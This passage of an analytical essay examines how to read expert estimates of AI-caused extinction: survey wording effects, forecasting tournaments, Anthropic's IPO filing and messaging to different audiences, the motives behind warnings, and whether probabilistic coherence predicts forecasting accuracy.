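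### Detailed stories and lists of parts

People can judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event it belongs to, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

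Some critics replied that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. This is a reasonable objection to the Linda problem, but another experiment in the same paper avoids it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference about the coming year. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a suspension. Typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

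This is the same design as the AI Impacts questions, with different people answering each version. The invasion gives the forecasters a cause for the break in relations, and "inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives researchers a cause for human extinction. A cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people seem to judge events as more likely when they are easier to imagine. This is the most natural explanation of the AI result, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The effect was also far smaller for AI, where the means differed by a fifth rather than more than threefold, perhaps because most of the researchers already had a cause in mind.

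In the related *unpacking effect*, people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students in 1994 how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Splitting an event into parts reminds people of ways it could happen.

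Leaving parts out has the opposite effect. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people what percentage of a car's failures to start came from each cause on a list. With the full list, people attributed about 8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake, so expertise doesn't provide much protection.

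This may be why the "extremely bad" answers were so low. That question lists four other possible futures, and researchers divide 100% among all five. The extinction questions describe only one terrible future, so researchers have to think of the alternatives themselves. If this explanation is right, we can't tell which question better measures the researchers' real opinion. Listing the alternatives may correct an exaggerated fear, or it may just lead researchers to give every option some probability because it is listed.

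### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know their field but aren't trained forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to compare specialists with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a few months or years ahead. From June to October, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with incentives to do both well.

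They never came close to agreeing about AI. As Grace and colleagues summarise the results, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave 3%, about eight times as much, and a small group of specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. (The 3% is the figure that Luckbox reported.)

The AI specialists' median is uncertain because so few of them took part in the tournament. Its 95% confidence interval, which reflects chance in who took part, runs from 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These ranges are wide and overlap slightly, so the true gap might be much smaller or considerably larger than eightfold. The gap between superforecasters and existential-risk specialists is more certain because their ranges don't overlap.

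The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the groups did about equally well overall. So neither a good record on politics nor expertise in AI is a reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate, 0.38% or 3%, to the other's. Near-term results also can't do much to settle who is right about extinction, because the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about the near term.

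### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked 912 American college graduates who were neither specialists nor superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the specialists' 3%. The institute then ran a follow-up with people from the same sample, using a different format. Participants first saw example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then completed "1 in X" for each risk.

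The median for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%. That would make dying from lightning a hundred times more likely than AI wiping out humanity this century. No plausible news about AI could explain such a drop, so at least one of the two medians is a very poor measure of what these people believe.

The follow-up changed two things at once by giving people a new answer format and a list of mostly tiny probabilities. The list may have lowered their answers, or odds may feel natural for unlikely dangers, as percentages do for elections. A better test would use the same examples in both formats and add a group that sees odds with only common events. Running it on AI researchers would be especially useful.

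AI researchers' estimates may well shift less easily, since they use numbers at work and some had an opinion before anyone asked. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Grace also argues that somebody who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the others. If reflecting on other unlikely events made people cut their estimates drastically, we would expect those researchers to give lower numbers.

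This is a good answer to the claim that "5%" is a tiny number rounded up, but a weaker answer to the worry that some respondents have no number in mind until they see the form. They may put 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 and 1 in a million when asked for odds, because each sounds small in its format. They believe that extinction is unlikely but possible, and neither figure adds much to that.

### More recent panels

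A newer project at the institute surveys the same people every month, which makes it easier to tell whether estimates shifted because experts changed their minds or because different experts responded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, panel members forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

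According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates are compatible because they assume different rates of progress, just as Dr A's 20% and 5% would be compatible if they assumed different regulation. Assuming rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from *any* cause was 15%, which is higher than the 10% for AI, as it has to be. The same experts answered both questions, and it probably helped that they could see that one event included the other.

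To get an overall risk from the 2% and the 10%, we need to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel's earlier report gave a figure of 23%, but this was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. You can be certain that 23% of a jury will vote to convict without thinking there is a 23% chance that the defendant is guilty. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement, a reader pointed out the mistake of treating the figure as a probability, and the institute corrected its wording.

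The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

A separate study, also published in 2026, shows what can happen when experts judge a long list of risks one by one. A group of 272 AI experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation on a similar scale that is harder to count. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

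1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

That is five times the panel's 16%, even though the panel's event needed only 50 deaths. Unpacking is only one possible explanation for the gap. The risks aren't independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, and if they all happened together, the overall risk could be little more than 10%. The groups of experts were also different, and the panel didn't count the less tangible kinds of damage. The comparison does rule out calculating an overall risk by adding up a list like this.

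The highest figures come from people who work on the danger full-time. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nearly everyone who takes up this work, or is invited to such a summit, already thinks the risk is serious, so these estimates don't represent the views of AI experts in general. They still deserve some attention, because the people who gave them have thought about the risk more than most.

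Some of the gap between 5% and 95% comes from how respondents interpreted the question. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, though one that might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two people who agreed about what would happen could therefore have given quite different numbers.

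### Who replied, and how much they know

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Among those who did reply, 47% put the risk from AI of any kind at 10% or more. If researchers with estimates that high were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 23% of the field, which is still a substantial minority.

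A bias that large seems unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit because of the extinction questions. AI Impacts also found that researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as all respondents.

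That result shows that the 5% estimate didn't come from campaigners replying in large numbers, but it also suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on whether respondents have studied the question. Expertise in AI doesn't make a researcher an expert on extinction risk if they have barely thought about it.

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, as far as they know, and that the wording effects are evidence against taking the exact figures at face value. The forecasts can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that date was 2047. These problems don't show that the real risk is below 5%, because people who are bad at forecasting can be wrong in either direction.

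The surveys show that many AI researchers think there is a real chance of disaster, so it is wrong to say that nobody in the field takes the idea seriously. Across the four wordings used in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. This finding about opinion holds whether or not 5% is the right answer.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey in January 2024 were all variations on researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. But the extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some researchers commented that they had other disasters in mind, so the median for extinction alone could be well below 5%.

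## Why do experts warn and reassure at once?

About a third of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey leaned towards a good outcome but still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. Their answers weren't published under their names, so they had little to gain from either warning or reassuring. So real uncertainty is enough to make one person do both. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is in the same position, with a p(doom) of 10% to 25%.

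Uncertainty doesn't explain why experts warn in one place and reassure in another. An expert who consistently puts the risk at 20% could give everyone both the warning and the reassurance, but many don't. The other likely explanations are the audience, financial and legal concerns, and a wish to alarm people without making them give up. Anthropic is a good case for testing these explanations because it discussed the same dangers with reporters, investors and the public in the ten weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned.

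### One company, several audiences

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The cover gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Later, among the risk factors, the company writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacks appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes that sentence in full, and it made the headlines.

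Taken literally, this means only that some people are worried. It gives no probability or date, so Anthropic's managers could have signed it whether they put the risk at 50% or 0.01%. Evan Hubinger's September post was a much stronger statement because it gave both a probability of "more than 10%" and a timeframe of ten years.

The press mostly found the filing extreme. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. But the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound normal.

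Both views can be right, because they seem to rest on different comparisons. Any mention of human extinction is startling compared with other companies' filings, but this one is mild compared with what Anthropic's own safety researchers had posted seven weeks earlier.

Several reporters also pointed to the length of the warnings, which is weaker evidence. A chart in Mills's article shows 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that such sprawling lists are common. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary business problems, such as losing a big customer or running short of computing power.

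Anthropic's IPO filing mostly presents even catastrophes as business problems. Before its release, the news site The State of AI predicted, largely correctly, that it would describe societal-scale risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models that develop faster than their safety measures "could adversely affect our business". Nolan found a warning that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing offers little to anyone but investors and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

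Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards show the effect of audience most clearly. In September, its spokesperson told City AM that the safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. In October, Anthropic conceded in the filing that they "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would have much more confidence in the safeguards than one who saw only the second.

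The law probably explains much of that difference. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that left a known danger out of its prospectus. A spokesperson has much less to fear from omitting the same danger from a press statement, and might put off a customer by including it.

But Anthropic gives both investors and the public a mix of warnings and good news, in different proportions. The filing also says that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), written for the public, opens with new proteins and a faster response to Ebola, then assesses progress on the unsolved technical problems of AI safety.

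Coxon went further in posts that Axios reproduced, accusing executives of hiding their fear from the press. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it fits an account in Obsolete's late-2024 article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* An employee of an unnamed AI company, possibly the same one, told Obsolete that they had discussed extinction with the relevant people "in very private settings" and thought the concern was usually genuine.

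Amodei has also given a public reason for measured language. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that in earlier years some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and that this made a backlash inevitable. He recommends a sober, factual tone instead. Speakers can follow that advice without hiding anything, but it makes a calm statement from Anthropic poor evidence that the speaker feels calm.

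### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and frightened politicians might pass rules that only the largest AI companies can afford to follow. Obsolete traces the charge to critics on the left and then to the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance. The investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

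The usual reply is that if fear helped sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell would be spreading it. Obsolete reviewed public statements by the leaders of the biggest technology companies and found only one, Elon Musk, who said outright that AI might end humanity. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger was overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. The winter 2025 AI Safety Index, a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found a similar pattern. Meta's leaders were the most dismissive, and Google's corporate statements rarely mentioned extreme risks, though the heads of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, often did.

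Sam Altman's record also counts against the charge. In 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI and had no AI to sell, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In 2025 he wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have changed his mind, but someone using doom as advertising would probably have given stronger warnings once he had a product to sell.

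This reply works better against the charge of an industry-wide conspiracy than against the same charge aimed at Anthropic alone, because different companies can profit from different messages. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is.

Fear of AI also hurts Anthropic. Gizmodo relayed a report that the prospectus would treat public hostility to AI as a "key risk factor", and after Coxon's posts Sacks called for a halt to the share sale. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. We can't tell from this whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

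People who reassure have interests too. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and Obsolete notes that its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. An agreement to slow AI down would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called Hinton's estimate unscientific, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work and that he had never worried about it.

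Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites, gives a motive in Zuckerberg's case. According to the book, Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings at a 2014 meeting because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI.

### Alarming people without making them give up

A speaker might also add the reassurance for the listener's sake. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1960s, mostly in connection with health. In 1965, Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening leaflets changed what students said about vaccination more than what they did. About 28% of students whose leaflet included a map to the health centre and advice on planning a visit got the injection, compared with about 3% of those whose leaflet left out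 these details.

Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model*, from 1992, is a well-known explanation of results like these. People who meet a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think so, they judge whether they can do anything that would work, which psychologists call *efficacy*. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger; otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated or by not thinking about it.

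Later reviews agree that efficacy helps but differ on how much a warning achieves without it. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people what they could do had a larger effect, and they found no circumstances in which fear backfired. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

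Either result gives someone like Geoffrey Hinton a good reason to say, as he did in November, that people can still do a lot to prevent extinction, but neither gives Dr A a reason to say "I am 95% sure we will come through fine". Hinton was telling listeners that action would work, while Dr A was telling them that the threat is small. That would make them less likely to act, so it was the wrong kind of reassurance if Dr A was trying to motivate people.

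This research is harder to apply to AI than to tetanus, because the public has no equivalent of a tetanus shot against superintelligence. A writer in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's posts left ordinary readers with nothing to do, since his main call to action was to fellow AI researchers. In the same article, the journalist Taylor Lorenz argued that such vague warnings would increase public anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". The health studies measured individual choices, so they are not evidence for or against her prediction about policy or Amodei's fear of a political backlash.

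### "If they believed it, they would stop"

A few days after the resignation, paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and had then published a plan to keep building. Many people can't take this at face value. They argue that nobody would keep building something they thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the builders can't really believe it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version aimed at Anthropic, in which critics infer from its conduct that its real aims are commercial and strategic.

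What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Most smokers know that smoking kills. Someone could likewise believe the warning and behave badly anyway, and the computer scientist Cal Newport seems to take Hubinger at his word in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

The companies' own explanation is competition, and Samuel Marks gave commercial pressure as one reason they keep going. Suppose, for example, that Dr A runs one of five leading AI companies and puts the risk of extinction by 2050 at 20% if that company closes and the other four carry on, 19% if it stays and does unusually good safety work, and 5% if all five stop. Dr A can't make the others stop, so the best available choice is to keep building, although the best outcome would be an agreement that binds everyone.

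A rival who thinks the risk is practically zero would keep building too, so building doesn't show whether a developer is worried. Worried and unworried developers should differ in their attitudes to a binding agreement, and the evidence on Anthropic's attitude is mixed. Its spokesperson told City AM in September that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable" way to pace the release of powerful models. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. But the critics in the Effective Altruism Forum post accuse Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation while keeping up an image of supporting it.

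The competition argument depends on the gap between a 19% and a 20% risk, which Dr A can't measure and has strong financial reasons to believe in. If Dr A's company makes the other four companies hurry, staying might raise the risk to 22%. Every AI company can make the same argument, including one whose managers don't believe in the danger.

Competition might justify keeping up with rivals, but it is a less convincing excuse for trying to beat them, and it doesn't easily explain why a worried company would push ahead with the work that worries it most. Hubinger's stated concern was recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, on the grounds that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting to investors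 that it is a competitive advantage.

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's scaling policy, the policy had always let the company revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The removal is therefore consistent with the competition argument, even though it looks like a retreat from beliefs that had become expensive. However, the article also says that employees had described the policy as one that "binds them to a mast".

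When the shares began trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing three weeks earlier that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. Amodei's promise and Mowshowitz's conclusion can both be true only if the rest of the industry slows down too, or if safety never requires Anthropic to fall behind. If Anthropic slows down alone and loses customers as a result, that will be much better evidence of what its leaders believe than anything they have said.

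### What a motive does to the evidence

Nearly everybody in this argument has something to gain, and a reader who ignored all of them would have few experts left. A small calculation shows what a motive should change. Suppose you think it is 50:50 whether some danger is serious, and then somebody warns you about it. This person profits from alarm, and would have warned you with a probability of 90% if the danger were serious and 80% if it weren't. Your estimate should rise only slightly:

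0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that the warning comes from somebody who loses money by giving it, and who would have spoken up with a probability of 50% if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't. Then your estimate should rise a lot:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

The first speaker's motive makes the warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. It would do that only if the speaker were more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones. A motive is therefore a reason to look for support from people who don't share it, such as academics with no stake in an AI company. Huang's reassurances might also be right, even though he sells chips.

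Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Axios reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Hubinger kept his job and said publicly, weeks before a share sale, that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This is good evidence that both men meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they are right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs and a large audience can also be a reward.

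It isn't always obvious whether a statement serves the speaker's interest. The filing's admission that safeguards are incomplete might drive customers away from Anthropic, but it also protects the company in court, so it is weaker evidence than the same admission in an advertisement. Huang's most useful remark is probably his statement in a public talk, quoted by Obsolete, that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Hubinger's statement that the risk from current models is low suits his employer, but he had just embarrassed that employer in front of millions of people, so it is better evidence than the same statement from a spokesperson.

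## Does incoherence make an expert less reliable, and how much weight should be lost?

An expert's motives are one reason to give a warning less weight, and bad arithmetic may be another. Suppose Dr A gives a 20% chance of extinction but is also 95% sure that we will come through fine, and the interview contains no date or condition that reconciles the two. Someone who wants to use these numbers has to decide what to replace them with, and how far to trust the replacement compared with other experts' numbers. The first question has a fairly neat mathematical answer. The second depends on evidence about human forecasters, which is decent but comes from topics very unlike human extinction.

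### A better score whatever happens

Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that scores better in every possible future. To see this for Dr A, we can treat "fine" as the opposite of extinction for now. The two numbers add up to 115%, so we take half of the extra 15 points from each and get 12.5% and 87.5%. We can then score each pair by adding its two squared errors, where a Brier score would average them.

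| What happens | Dr A's 20% and 95% | Adjusted 12.5% and 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.8² + 0.95² = 1.5425 | 0.875² + 0.875² = 1.53125 |
| No extinction by 2050 | 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425 | 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.03125 |

Lower scores are better, so the adjusted pair wins by 0.01125 in both rows. A graph helps explain why the margin is the same. Its horizontal axis is the probability of extinction, and its vertical axis is the probability of coming through fine. The perfect forecast is (1, 0) if extinction happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't. A forecast's score is its squared distance from whichever of these points turns out to be right.

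Coherent forecasts all lie on the straight line between those corners, where the two numbers add up to 1. Dr A's forecast is off the line, and the shortest path from it meets the line at a right angle at (0.125, 0.875). Dr A's point, this new point and either corner therefore form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras, moving to the line reduces the squared distance to that corner by the square of the distance moved, which is 2 × 0.075² = 0.01125. The reduction is the same for both corners, so we don't need to know which future will happen.

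The adjustment still helps if someone objects that "fine" means more than survival. The probabilities of *extinct* and *fine* can then add up to less than 100%, but not more. (*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) distinguishes such upper limits from rules that fix a total exactly.) The nearest coherent pair is still 12.5% and 87.5%, but in a third possible future people survive in a terrible state, so neither event happens. In that future the adjustment improves Dr A's score from 0.9425 to 0.78125, a larger improvement than in the other two.

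Bruno de Finetti had proved the result for squared errors. Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect their best score when they state what they believe. In their example, somebody who believes an event is 60% likely but announces 65% raises their expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.2425. Absolute error, which doesn't square the gap, is not proper, because the same exaggeration would lower its expected value from 0.48 to 0.47. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the theorem also holds for many scores that aren't sums of the errors on separate events.

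The adjustment improves Dr A's score but adds no knowledge of AI, and it doesn't show that 12.5% is a better estimate than 20%. Estimates of 20% for extinction and 80% for survival would score worse than Dr A's original pair if humanity survives (0.08 against 0.0425), and 5% and 95% would score worse if it doesn't (1.805 against 1.5425). Only extinction probabilities between about 12.2% and 14.6% would beat Dr A's pair whatever happens. But if the 95% was a slip of the tongue, the adjustment replaces Dr A's real estimate of 20% with one that nobody gave.

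For an event and its opposite, this kind of adjustment is an average. Dr A's reassurance implies a 5% risk, and 12.5% is halfway between 5% and 20%. Other rules need different adjustments. An expert who gave both medians from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 10% for failure to control AI and 5% for AI of any kind, would end up with 7.5% for both.

The answer also depends on what "nearest" means. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares squared distance with a measure from information theory called generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence. Squared distance subtracts the same number of percentage points from each probability, while the other measure reduces both by the same proportion, which would turn Dr A's numbers into 20 ÷ 115 = 17.4% and 95 ÷ 115 = 82.6%. If we instead apply the construction in the theorem's proof to a logarithmic score, which penalises confident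 mistakes more severely, the risk is about 10.3%. These three reasonable repairs therefore give risks from about 10% to 17%, and we can't use geometry to determine which is closest to the real risk.

### Repairing real forecasts

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the improvement may be too small to matter. For Dr A, it is less than 1% of the score if extinction happens. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the improvement for five panels totalling 160 judges. The judges were business students forecasting share prices, other students forecasting the economy, basketball fans forecasting two games, and homeowners in Houston answering questions about house prices and pollution.

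Each judge gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations of two simple events, such as "this share rises and that one doesn't". The combinations gave judges many chances to contradict themselves. The researchers then compared four sets of Brier scores.

| Panel | Judges | Forecasts as given | Each judge adjusted alone | Plain average of the judges | Whole panel adjusted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
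| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Adjusting each judge alone cut the average score by 9% to 19%, which is a good result for a calculation that uses no new information. But correcting the judges' arithmetic couldn't improve their understanding of the stock market. Even after adjustment, the share-price and Houston judges scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

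In four of the five panels, a plain average of the incoherent judges' answers also beat adjusting each judge's answers separately to make them coherent. Adjusting the whole panel together did best, beating the plain average by about 3% to 14%.

### Are coherent people better forecasters?

None of this shows whether to trust Dr A less than an expert whose numbers are consistent, because the theorem compares Dr A's forecast only with repaired versions of it. Another expert, Dr B, could be perfectly coherent and much further from the truth.

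The most direct evidence comes from the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, gave it to people in three forecasting tournaments that offered rewards. In all three, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured.

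In an earlier poster, Ho and Budescu (2020) reported a correlation of −0.41 between coherence and Brier score among 243 people who forecast on the public website Good Judgment Open (negative because a low Brier score is good). That is strong for a psychological test, but coherence accounted for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation), so many incoherent people must have forecast better than many coherent ones. The scale also uses a series of questions, whereas Dr A's interview provides one pair of numbers.

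Past accuracy is a better guide when it exists. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, call it the one factor that consistently predicts accuracy better than any other. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. According to a newsletter article, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Its reasoning tasks alone, without any forecasts, explained about 40% of the variation. If coherence works the same way, a contradiction like Dr A's is a mild warning sign, but consistent numbers don't show that an expert is exceptionally good.

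In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) used coherence to decide how much each person should count in an average. They adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people who had needed less adjustment. This improved on a plain average by up to 30%. Their data included 58 psychology students who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the students judged how likely it was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

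Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed those students' answers to separate the two steps. They adjusted everybody's probabilities first, so any further gain had to come from the weights. Weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4%. It cut the error by up to 38.0% for another 2,858 people, who had done a puzzle about two species of turtle that involved working out some probabilities from others.

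Both figures are the best results from many combinations of settings. The researchers also measured absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, and their harshest weights often produced answers close to 0% or 100%. Part of the 21.4% may therefore reflect extra confidence, which lowers absolute error when most of the confident people are right. Extra confidence can't explain the whole gain, because Karvetski's team had found a large gain using squared error.

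Other studies found similar results, but the gains vary. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) studied nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting the estimates by their likely credibility improved them. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) tested both forecasts and events with known odds. Adjusting the answers always made them more accurate, but the benefit of weighting depended on the method and was weaker on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights.

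Ho's *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* compared many ways of combining forecasts. Among the methods that used people's test scores, keeping only the forecasts of a highly coherent group worked best. The best method overall was a statistical one that ignored individual differences, though such methods were less consistent.

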